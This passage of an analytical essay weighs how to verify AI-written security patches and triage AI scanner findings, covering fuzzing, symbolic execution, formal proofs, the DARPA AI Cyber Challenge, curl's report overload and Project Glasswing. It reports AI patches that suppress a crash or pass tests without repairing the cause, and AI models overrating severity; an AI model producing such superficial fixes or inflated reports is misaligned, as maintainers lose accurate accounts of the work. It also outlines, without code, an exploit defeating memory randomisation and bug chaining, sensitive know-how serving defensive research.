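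The three best agents stopped the original reproducer in more than 97% of tasks. When their patches also had to stop the other crashing inputs, the success rate fell to 76% to 82%. It fell to 57% to 59% when the patched program also had to pass the project's tests and give the right output on harmless inputs. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw improved the best agent's result by only about two percentage points.

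Wang and colleagues used fuzzing both to write patches and to test them. Their agent, Kumushi, first fuzzes the vulnerable program for up to 12 hours to collect many inputs that crash it by different routes. Functions that keep appearing on those routes are more likely to contain the underlying mistake, so Kumushi gives the patch writer a ranked list of them.

On 178 flaws, Kumushi and Codex both produced patches that stopped the original crash and passed the project's tests in nearly every case. New crashing inputs from fuzzing then defeated 13% of Kumushi's patches and 12% of Codex's. Three reviewers examined each surviving patch and judged that 15% of Kumushi's and 22% of Codex's stopped the crash without repairing the cause. The reviewers were graduate students in security research and didn't have to produce an attack to support each judgment. Codex lacked Kumushi's extra crashing inputs,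 but it also lacked the list of functions and the written advice on what makes a good fix, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the inputs.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, used developers' tests, as Le and colleagues did. They collected 209 flaws for which the developers had added new tests along with the official fix, and ran three AI repair systems on them. The table compares their result with the others.

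| Study | What the patches had already passed | Stricter check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, best three agents | Original reproducer | More crashing inputs from fuzzers | 16% to 23% |
| Wang and colleagues, Kumushi and Codex | Original reproducer and project tests | More crashing inputs from fuzzers | 12% to 13% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, first round | First reproducer | Search by an AI attacker | 41% |
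| Le and colleagues, three Claude models | Original reproducer | Developers' new tests | 33% to 44% |
| Yu and colleagues, three repair systems | Original reproducer and project tests | Developers' new tests | More than 40% |

The patches and flaws differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the checks. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that have to be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes, which makes their tasks harder than usual. Iranmanesh and colleagues used a smaller model and many flaws that cause no crash. The last two studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent.

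A patch can also close the flaw and still fail the developers' tests. Both of those studies give an example from the programming language PHP, whose `range` function produces a sequence of values between two limits. Certain mixtures of types made the function treat a non-text value as text and crash. An AI-written patch made the function report an error whenever it reached that point with a non-text value. This prevented the crash and passed PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` is a legitimate request that should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, and with the AI's patch it returned an error. The patch didn't meet the second condition for a correct patch, that legitimate inputs should behave as before, and a search for bypasses wouldn't have revealed this.

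Newer models do better on these tests, though their progress is slower than it appears from replaying the reproducer. In the study by Le and colleagues, 44% of the Claude Sonnet 4.0 patches that stopped the reproducer failed the developers' tests, compared with 33% for the later Claude Opus 4.7. The projects' older regression tests barely distinguished the models, since about 95% or more of the patches passed them every time.

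The password-manager company 1Password found a much lower success rate when it tested AI-written patches for six recent flaws that needed complicated fixes. According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, only 26.0% of the patches removed the flaw without materially changing the program's behaviour or creating new security problems. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* gives the number of patches as more than 6,000. But six flaws are still a small sample, and some of the prompts contained wrong advice about the fix. The 26.0% is therefore better evidence that bad information makes patches worse than of how often a careful user would fail.

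### Incomplete fixes by people

People were releasing incomplete fixes long before AI began writing patches. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. According to the summary in *Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), about 12% of the security patches were defective. About 7% failed to remove the flaw completely, and another 5% introduced a new one.

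The causes resemble those in AI-written patches. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies three common ones. Developers were misled by how the crash looked, overlooked similar modules with the same problem, or made a new mistake in the fix. The first is what went wrong in the AI's patch for mruby. The second is how the picture viewer's maintainer would miss the thumbnail code.

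Gaps in official fixes can last for years. Iranmanesh and colleagues took attacks that still worked after an official fix and checked each project's later history to see whether the developers had closed the gap. They could determine the outcome for 23 gaps in 19 projects. The developers had closed 14 of them, after a median of just over two years. The other nine were still open in August 2026, between a year and a half and ten years after the original fix, and the researchers have reported all nine. An open gap isn't always a danger to users, because an attacker may have no way to reach the faulty code in a real product.

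Comparing the 7% with the rates for AI doesn't show that people write much better patches, because the official fixes had been through whatever review the projects required before release, whereas most of the AI patches came straight from the tool. Iranmanesh and colleagues also searched their 101 official fixes for gaps and found candidates in 40. On those 40 flaws, the baseline agent's single patches blocked an average of 42.1% of the attacks that the developers had missed.

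### Do these studies show a need for exploits?

For memory errors, this evidence supports testing patches with more reproducers, but not with working exploits, let alone exploit chains. The extra inputs that Shen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used only had to crash the program or trigger a sanitizer. Turning those crashes into control of the machine would not have exposed any more bad patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues call their attacks exploits, but their system accepts any input that reaches the flaw through the real program and makes the security failure visible. None of the studies used an exploit chain to judge a patch.

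Reproducing a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on a server is nearly the same as exploiting it, so the objection's distinction between the two hardly exists in practice for such flaws. The Java half of the P2Patch benchmark includes several of them, and a rule that allowed an AI model to write reproducers but not exploits would be hard to apply to them.

Someone may still need the skill of attacking to find the next reproducer. P2Patch is good evidence that this skill is useful, but weaker evidence that defenders need it, because none of these studies compared an AI attacker with a fuzzer on the same patches. A fuzzer might have found some of the same bypasses in the C and C++ programs.

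A fuzzer that only watches for crashes would never have found the gap in plexus-utils, because the library writes the file to the wrong folder without crashing. The fuzzer would need an oracle that checks where each file lands, and it would have to generate a folder name that begins with the name of the right one. An attacker who knows how such checks go wrong would try that early, and a reviewer reading the line of code that compares the two paths might too. In the P2Patch benchmark, the baseline agent had no reproducer or attacker to help it, but its patch for plexus-utils blocked the attack that the 2016 fix had missed.

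## Verifying a patch without an exploit

The strongest argument for verifying patches without exploits is that other methods can cover more attacks, whereas an exploit tests a patch against only one. A patch's correctness depends on the patched code, the rule the code must follow and the machine that runs the program, and a defender can examine all three without attacking anything.

*SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu, Li, Shu and colleagues, 2025) surveys 64 repair tools and divides patch checks into two groups. Dynamic validation runs the patched program, usually on an exploit and some test cases. Static validation examines the code without running it.

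### Running the scanner again

The quickest static check is to scan the patched code with the tool that raised the original warning. The scan covers the whole program, so in the picture viewer it would probably still flag the thumbnail code, which the finder's reproducer never reaches.

A missing warning is weak evidence that a patch is right. Some scanners accept any comparison as a check, even if the programmer typed 640 instead of 64. A patch can also move the copying step to a place that the scanner can't follow. Hu and colleagues conclude that static validation produces many false negatives, partly because the tools have a limited set of rules. Rescanning is still good for finding other copies of a known mistake.

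### Solving for an input that breaks the rule

Symbolic execution replaces the program's actual input with unknowns and works out which conditions an input must meet to reach each point in the code. A constraint solver then looks for values that meet those conditions and break the rule being checked.

Let n be the stored length of the caption. The copying step breaks the rule if n > 64, and the patched viewer reaches that step only if n ≤ 64. The solver therefore looks for a value with

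n ≤ 64 and n > 64.

No such value exists, so no file can overrun the caption space by this route. If the programmer had typed 65 by mistake, the conditions would be n ≤ 65 and n > 64, and the solver would return n = 65. Rerunning the finder's file, with its stored length of 500, would have missed this mistake. The thumbnail route has no check, so the solver would return some value above 64, which a tester could use to build a reproducer. *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* similarly argues that a successful proof covers every possible input, and that a proof that the property fails supplies a concrete counterexample.

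The solver's result is reliable only if its model of the machine is accurate. Suppose the viewer reads the stored length as a number that can be negative. A length of −1 passes the new check, but the copying step may interpret the same bits as a very large positive number. A solver that models the machine's arithmetic can find this flaw, but one that assumes the length is positive will wrongly report that the patch is safe.

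Large programs also have too many routes for symbolic execution to explore them all. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion routes, and loops add more. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a trial of this method on 21 known logic bugs, where a program fails to follow its intended rules, in SQLite and three other open-source projects. Researchers told Claude Mythos 5 which rule each bug broke. The model spotted 13 of the bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

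### Comparing the old program with the new one

Sarker and Lahiri's comparison of old and new behaviour checks only for unwanted changes. It can't show that the flaw is gone, since an unpatched program would match itself. It therefore works best alongside another method.

Comparing the output of the patched and unpatched versions of a program can expose damage that the project's own tests miss. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written patch for the image library libavif that stopped a crash but produced the wrong colours along edges, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels on which the colour conversion depended. Another patch, for the archive library commons-compress, replaced relative links with absolute ones during unpacking, when it only needed to check where the links led. The comparison could reveal either change if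 the test files included an image or archive that the change affected.

When a trusted fix already exists, the same comparison can detect flaws that don't cause a crash. Anthropic's researchers scored their 21 logic bugs this way, counting an input as triggering a bug if the official patch changed the program's output or return value for that input.

### Asking experts about the cause

An expert reviewer tries to work out why the program failed and whether the patch removes the cause. Zhang and colleagues measured how much this review adds to automatic checks. They gave two AI agents 63 flaws from a US government competition, each with a reproducer. Claude Code wrote patches that compiled, stopped the reproducer and passed the functional tests for 53 flaws, but two experts accepted its patches for only 33. A simpler agent, MultiRetrieval, passed the automatic checks on 57 flaws, and the experts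 accepted its patches for 31.

The experts rejected patches that had passed the reproducer test. Some patches capped the number of times a loop could run without fixing the bug that made it run forever. Others fixed one use of a dangerous memory function but not the function itself. One added a stray instruction that made part of the program's encoding code unreachable.

Reviewing each agent's patches took about one person-week, or 45 minutes per flaw. At that rate, reviewing patches for the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received from Anthropic by November 2026 would take almost two person-years. Reviewers also need to know the project. In the network analyser Wireshark, some AI-written patches confused a packet's stated length with the length the program has verified, and a reviewer who doesn't know which is which could make the same mistake. The maintainer of a newly discovered flaw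 also starts with much less information than Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' data on each flaw.

### Fixes that remove a whole class of flaw

Developers can sometimes prevent overruns without finding each faulty copying step. They can have the compiler add a bounds check to every memory access, or rewrite the program in a memory-safe language such as Rust, where such checks are the default. Either change would stop the caption overrun, the identical one in the thumbnail code and any similar ones that nobody has found yet.

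After a change like this, the maintainer has to confirm that the protection covers the whole program, including any older libraries it calls and any code that programmers have exempted from the checks. This requires knowing how the program is built, but it doesn't require testing individual exploits or any skill in attacking.

Even with memory safety, a failed bounds check usually stops the program, so a malicious file could still close the viewer. A crash may be all an attacker needs to take a server offline. Memory safety also doesn't prevent other kinds of flaws, such as the path traversal flaw in plexus-utils, which survived for nine years in Java, a memory-safe language. Developers also have to trust the compiler, and Anthropic's tests found a previously undisclosed bug in Rust's. Because every line of a rewrite is new, most of the verification work shifts to checking that legitimate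 behaviour is preserved.

A broad fix can repair flaws that nobody has reproduced. In one example from the competition, the networking tool shadowsocks contained five memory overflows at different places in one large function. Three AI systems repaired overflows there without having reproducers for them, although two of them could write patches only when they had a reproducer to start from. Zhang and colleagues explain that the overflows all followed one pattern, and some of the systems recognised it and fixed every instance together.

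### Google's CodeMender

CodeMender, a commercial agent that Google DeepMind originally developed, combines several of these checks with exploits. According to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, the agent traces how data moves through a program, then builds the program and runs a proof-of-concept exploit to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. After the agent writes a patch, a language model judges whether it removes the root cause and preserves intended behaviour. A developer must approve the change before it enters the code base.

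Google Cloud presents the exploits mainly as a way to discard false alarms and decide what to fix first. To validate patches, it relies on the judge and on tests of "program equivalence". The phrase can't be literal, because a patch that changed nothing would leave the flaw in place, but it describes checking that the program otherwise behaves as before, which an exploit can't do. The product page gives no figures on how many patches are correct. Google offers the full system, with its specialised cyber model, only to a few governments and trusted partners.

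### Proving that no input breaks the rule

Formal verification goes further than any of these methods. Someone writes the rule in a formal language, as a specification, and a person or an AI model then writes a mathematical proof that the program obeys it. A proof checker examines every step and accepts or rejects the proof. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues that if AI makes such proofs cheap enough, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw.

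Formal proofs used to take far too much work for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains why language models suit this work. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again, so the error only wastes time. People need to trust only the checker, a small program that has itself been verified.

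Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a verification company. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project. Each library already had fuzz tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the researchers turned the expected result of each test into a formal property that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

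Over a few weeks, Claude completed proofs for 239 of these entry points, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a total that averages about 750,000 lines per entry point. Nobody could review that much by hand, so the result depends on the checker and on having chosen the right properties.

The news site RBC-Ukraine reports in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that the project also had Claude fix the bugs it found and then write new proofs for the changed programs. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another was a counter that could fall below zero and cause an out-of-bounds write during decompression. A new proof rules out any bypass of the patch that the fuzz test can reach. If the picture viewer's test made thumbnails as well as opening pictures, Claude could not have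 completed a proof until someone had fixed both copies of the mistake.

The guarantees apply only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model standing in for Linux. Most computers and phones use other processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code. The proofs also leave out functions that the fuzz tests never call and flaws that appear only when several threads run at once. For some targets Claude found no proof, which might mean that the program was faulty or only that the proof was too hard. EconoTimes lists proofs for programs that needed no changes among the material to be released, but not the proofs for patched programs, which would be the most useful here.

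Comparing the effort with seL4 also slightly overstates the new work's advantage, because the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4, that the kernel does what its specification requires. Still, proving the absence of crashes in 123 libraries within a few weeks would not have been feasible by hand.

Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for memory operations that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code hadn't changed, but the latest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof. He estimated that repairing it would take several days, and eventually gave the job to an AI agent. Patches make such repairs more common because they change the code that the old proof covered.

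### The property nobody stated

A proof covers only the property in the specification. A proof that plexus-utils never crashes would have been valid in 2016, but it would not have ruled out the path traversal.

A proof can cover the right code and still miss a vulnerability. The plexus-utils developers could have proved that their 2016 path check worked exactly as written. The bypass would still have worked, because they wrongly assumed that the check kept files inside the folder.

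kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, tested a compression program with a computer-checked proof. One of its main theorems states that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This is a strong result, but by itself it doesn't cover a file that an attacker has written by hand, since such a file need not come from the program's own compressor. An AI agent ran more than 105 million fuzzing tests on the program and found a buffer overflow in the runtime software of Lean, the language that the developers had used. The proof had assumed that this software worked.

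Proofs are now easier to write, so more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. Writing a specification can still expose mistakes, because it forces the writer to say exactly what the code should do. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formal verification of parts of the Monad blockchain found bugs that a review by Claude Opus 4.8 had missed.

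In Anthropic's experiment with 21 logic bugs, Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered more of them when the researchers supplied the rule than when it had to infer the rule from the code. The number rose from 11 to 20 when it reviewed the code, and from eight to 21 when it attempted informal proofs that the code was correct. Fuzzing found no bugs without the rule and only one with it.

Someone who checks a patch usually has this advantage, because the report of the flaw identifies a rule that the program broke. Missing specifications should therefore be less of a problem when checking patches than when searching for new flaws. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, since the model was looking for bugs in unpatched code, not for gaps that a patch had left. A report can also state the rule too narrowly. For example, the rule "Captions must not overrun memory when the viewer opens a picture"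 would not cover the thumbnail code.

### Patches without reproducers in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built AI systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help, and seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. The rules on reproducers changed between rounds, so the competition provides a rough natural experiment on whether a patch writer needs a reproducer.

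Accounts of the final give the number of planted flaws as either 63 or 70. Zhang and colleagues, who include the competition's organisers and worked from its official database, count 63 in the 48 scored projects. The organisers excluded five other projects for lacking fuzzing harnesses, which may explain the higher figure.

In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it also had its own reproducer. The organisers dropped this requirement because it disadvantaged systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. In the final, they accepted patches without reproducers and tested every patch against the reproducers from all the teams. *PatchIsland* reports that they then checked the patches by hand. A team still needed a reproducer to score for discovering a flaw.

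The scoring encouraged teams to take some risks. A patch earned between three and six points, compared with one or two for a reproducer. A team that was right half the time on a project lost only 6% of its points there, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. But late submissions earned fewer points, down to half at the deadline.

Four teams wrote patches only for flaws they could reproduce. The other three, Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, also patched suspected flaws, but only as a last resort and in limited numbers. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its patches for reproduced flaws had done. Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time for a project had passed. Lacrosse held its patches until 30 minutes before the deadline, when they were worth little more than half the points.

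The table shows how many of the submitted patches were valid for the five teams whose accuracy Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail.

| Team | Would patch without a reproducer | Valid patches |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | No | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | No | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | No | 79.2% |
| Theori | Yes | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | Yes | 23.3% |

The percentages for Theori and Fuzzing Brain also include patches they wrote with reproducers, so they don't show that patches without reproducers are usually wrong. Most of the two teams' invalid submissions came in bursts on one or two projects, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems wrote many patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Theori still lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

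Zhang and colleagues don't give a separate success rate for patches without reproducers. The closest figure comes from the bundles in which teams linked their findings about a flaw. Of the 85 bundles that contained a patch and a reproducer, 79 were correct. Of the three that contained a patch and a scanner report but no reproducer, one was correct. Three cases are too few to support a rate, and the repairs in shadowsocks are evidence against a low one. The competition therefore shows that an AI system can write a correct patch for a flaw it hasn't reproduced, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

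The more accurate teams tended to test their patches against several reproducers, fuzz the patched program or use a language model to criticise the patch. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, though its perfect score may also reflect which flaws it chose to patch. None of these checks required a working exploit, because the competition's "proof of vulnerability" only had to make a program misbehave, for example by crashing. The organisers used both the teams' pooled reproducers and human review to decide which patches were correct.

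## Scanner findings without exploits: false alarms and overload

Before anyone can check a patch, someone has to decide that the flaw is worth patching. Exploits might matter more for this decision than for the check. A scanner that can't exploit its findings, or chain them together, may mainly cause alert fatigue, the loss of attention that sets in when most warnings turn out not to matter. The argument has four premises:

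1. Most of a scanner's findings are false, or lie in code that no attacker can reach.
2. People have to check the findings, and their time limits how many flaws they can fix.
3. Severity scores don't reliably show which findings to check first.
4. Only a demonstrated attack, ideally a complete exploit chain, separates the dangerous findings from the rest.

If all four are true, an AI model that scans code but refuses to write exploits does little for defenders, because it adds to a list of findings they already can't finish. Discovery alone would also help attackers only a little, because they would have to sort through the same list.

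Security professionals already treat vulnerability assessment and penetration testing as separate services. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes vulnerability assessment as typically automated, with no exploitation. In penetration testing, a person usually explores the system by hand and tries to exploit a real flaw.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

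Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scanner examines 10,000 places in a program's code, 100 of which contain a flaw. The scanner catches 90% of the flaws and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other 9,900 places. The maintainer receives 90 real warnings and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of the warnings are real, despite the low false alarm rate, because harmless places outnumber flawed ones by 99 to one.

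If b is the share of places that contain a flaw, t the share of flaws that the scanner catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of warnings that are real = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

Now suppose an AI agent tries to make a reproducer for every warning. It confirms 80% of the real flaws and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms, perhaps because its test harness has a bug.

| List | Real flaws | False alarms | Share that is real |
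|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Warnings with a reproducer | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| Warnings without a reproducer | 18 | 490 | 4% |

If each warning takes an hour to check, reproduction cuts the work from 585 hours (about 15 working weeks) to 77 hours (about two weeks). But it also discards 18 real flaws, on top of the 10 that the scanner missed. Those 18 may still be harmful, since the agent may have lacked the hardware or the software version that triggers them. The maintainer would have to check about 28 discarded warnings to find each real flaw, so it makes sense to leave the discarded warnings until last.

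The same tools give a larger share of false warnings on a well-tested program. If only 10 of the 10,000 places contained a flaw, fewer than 2% of the warnings would be real. Among the warnings that could be reproduced, about 59% would be real.

Suppose the agent then writes working exploits for 20 of the 72 reproduced flaws and for none of the five false alarms. A maintainer who looked only at flaws with an exploit would avoid the five false alarms but miss 52 real flaws. Reproduction has already removed almost all the false alarms, so writing exploits is worthwhile only if the 20 flaws are more dangerous than the other 52.

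### How curl's problem changed

curl is a free program and library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its vulnerability reports throughout the rise of AI.

In 2025 people submitted large numbers of invalid, AI-written reports to the project. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes what Stenberg tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them in public helped only somewhat. He also found that reporters labelled every report critical, so the stated severity didn't help identify the serious ones. The project stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026.

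The invalid reports had largely disappeared by spring. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) says 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, a share at or above its level before AI. More of the reports that weren't vulnerabilities described real bugs with no effect on security. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

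Better reports didn't reduce the work. By May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that for each report, someone has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the bug first appeared, write a public advisory and discuss all of it with the reporter. He was already working more than 50 hours a week, and his wife had begun to worry about it.

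Stenberg's description fits overload better than alert fatigue. People with alert fatigue stop looking closely at warnings, while curl's maintainers kept assessing them to the point of exhaustion. They then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg said in August that he would be surprised if the break had caused a serious incident, but that it was too early to know.

Cimpanu (2026), in *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, reports that several programmes that pay for bug reports had either shut down or banned AI-written reports. The Internet Bug Bounty, which large technology companies fund, had been paused since March and had cut its rewards by up to 75%.

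In November curl received a batch of reports that tests the alert-fatigue argument more directly. Anthropic had launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI findings to open-source maintainers without human review. It sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once, with reproducers. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
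| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

This batch contradicts the premise that most findings are false, since 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but it supports the premise that most findings don't matter for security. The reproducers could show that curl misbehaved, but not that the misbehaviour would hurt anyone. Many recent reports describe odd combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The 11% share of real vulnerabilities also partly reflects a stricter standard, since the maintainers had recently decided to reject more trivial issues.

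Another test of OSS Scanner gave a much better result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers assessed 97 high- or critical-severity findings from an early version. They found that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports or known issues, and one was invalid. The curl findings were all of medium or low claimed severity, and curl is unusually well tested. Who judged the findings may also matter, because penetration testers can confirm that a flaw is real, but maintainers know which uses of their software they intend to protect.

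### Project Glasswing's funnel

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and publishes the results at each stage. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, lists 23,019 candidate flaws at the first stage. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives the numbers of reports and patches that Anthropic's dashboard showed alongside that total.

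| Stage | May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patches as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

Most candidates have never reached a maintainer. Outside security firms had reviewed 17% of them by November. The firms reproduce each finding before they judge it, and they confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. That rate may not hold for all the candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look severe. Anthropic also counts a finding as confirmed if it duplicates a known bug or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The confirmation rate could therefore be high even if many findings don't matter.

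In the May figures, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. So 28% were real flaws that the model had overrated, about three times the share that were false.

Skipping human review left maintainers to do some of the sorting. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reports that by 8 October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. The November dashboard shows only 3,225. Anthropic explains that it dropped many reports from the count because they duplicated its other findings, and some because it had withdrawn them. On these figures, about a third of the unreviewed reports were redundant or mistaken.

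VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard counts 629 patches. VulnCheck also takes the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first, but Anthropic's glossary defines these duplicates as repeats of its own findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly valid and partly based on a misreading. He adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

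VulnCheck's strongest evidence is that, of the 442 published CVEs it had linked to Anthropic by November, it knew of attacks using only two (0.45%). One was a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that lets a stranger read the site's database. Anthropic's list rates that flaw critical, so in that case the severity score was a good guide to whether attackers would use it.

The 0.45% is weak evidence that the other 440 flaws are harmless. Many became public only recently, attackers may have used some without anyone noticing, and private reporting is meant to get a patch out before attackers learn of the flaw. We also can't tell whether the flaws Anthropic found are unusually unimportant without the same figure for flaws found by others. But if the true share is anywhere near that low, it also counts against using exploits to set priorities, because far more flaws could have a working exploit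 than attackers ever use. A defender who ranked flaws only by whether an exploit exists would still have a long list.

### The US federal clearinghouse

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it. According to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, companies take part voluntarily.

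Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, an existing web platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute operates for the government. VINCE passes the report to Gold Eagle for triage. According to an official quoted in Gold (2026), *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, the clearinghouse then keeps participants from duplicating work and makes sure that someone validates each flaw. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first and work on the fixes.

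These accounts don't specify what evidence validation requires. The launch announcement, quoted in Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, mentions only that the initiative will "coordinate scanning verifications". That could mean running a reproducer, writing an exploit or having a second AI model read the code. The second model would take the least effort but remove the fewest false alarms.

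Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. It could help even without exploits, because merging duplicate reports only requires comparing the flaws. Duplicates made up 11 of the 97 findings in the OSS Scanner test.

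### What exploits and chains add to a reproducer

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Help Net Security that a report with "a real exploit attached" is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it right away. He doesn't say that an exploit is necessary, and an engineer could also verify a report right away by running a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw. Stenberg asks reporters for a reproducer, partly because developers can turn it into a regression test, but he doesn't ask them to show that the flaw can be used to take over a machine.

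An exploit can still change how urgently people treat a flaw. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a memory error in curl that a malicious server could trigger during an upload. The server could use the error first to learn where curl keeps its data in memory, which defeats address space layout randomization, and then to run its own code. Tong supplied a complete environment in which the maintainers could watch the exploit work. They confirmed the flaw within hours, gave it curl's first "high" rating since 2023 and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

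The maintainers might have given the flaw a lower rating if the report had shown only a crash. The exploit proved that an attacker could take control, but it did not show how likely that was. The maintainers say a crash is still the most likely outcome of a real attack, because taking control requires an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of memory that differs between systems.

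The curl attack used one flaw twice, so it wasn't strictly a chain, but a chain of two separate flaws can work the same way. One might only reveal a memory address, and the other might corrupt memory in a way useless without that address. A maintainer who rated them separately could reasonably call both minor. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, regards Mythos Preview's ability to chain several bugs in this way as part of a "step change".

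People can't check for chains by hand once the list is long. Fifty minor flaws can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Most combinations are useless, and a skilled attacker would dismiss them quickly, but an AI model skilled at attacking could still save defenders a great deal of time by checking them.

Even so, a failed search for chains is a poor reason to move a flaw down the list, because the rest of the chain may be in software the model never saw. This is a particular problem for the maintainer of a single library. The picture viewer's maintainer can't rule out a chain that ends in the operating system, but a company that runs both can at least test them together.

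A company can also set priorities without exploits, because it usually knows which of its machines are reachable from the internet, which features it has switched on and which data would do the most harm if it leaked. Stenberg points out that curl's maintainers can't take such facts into account, because they don't know how people use their software. An exploit from the finder doesn't provide this information.

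### Why not fix everything?

Ranking flaws is useful only because people can't fix them all. If AI makes fixes easy enough, a maintainer could skip the ranking and fix every confirmed flaw.

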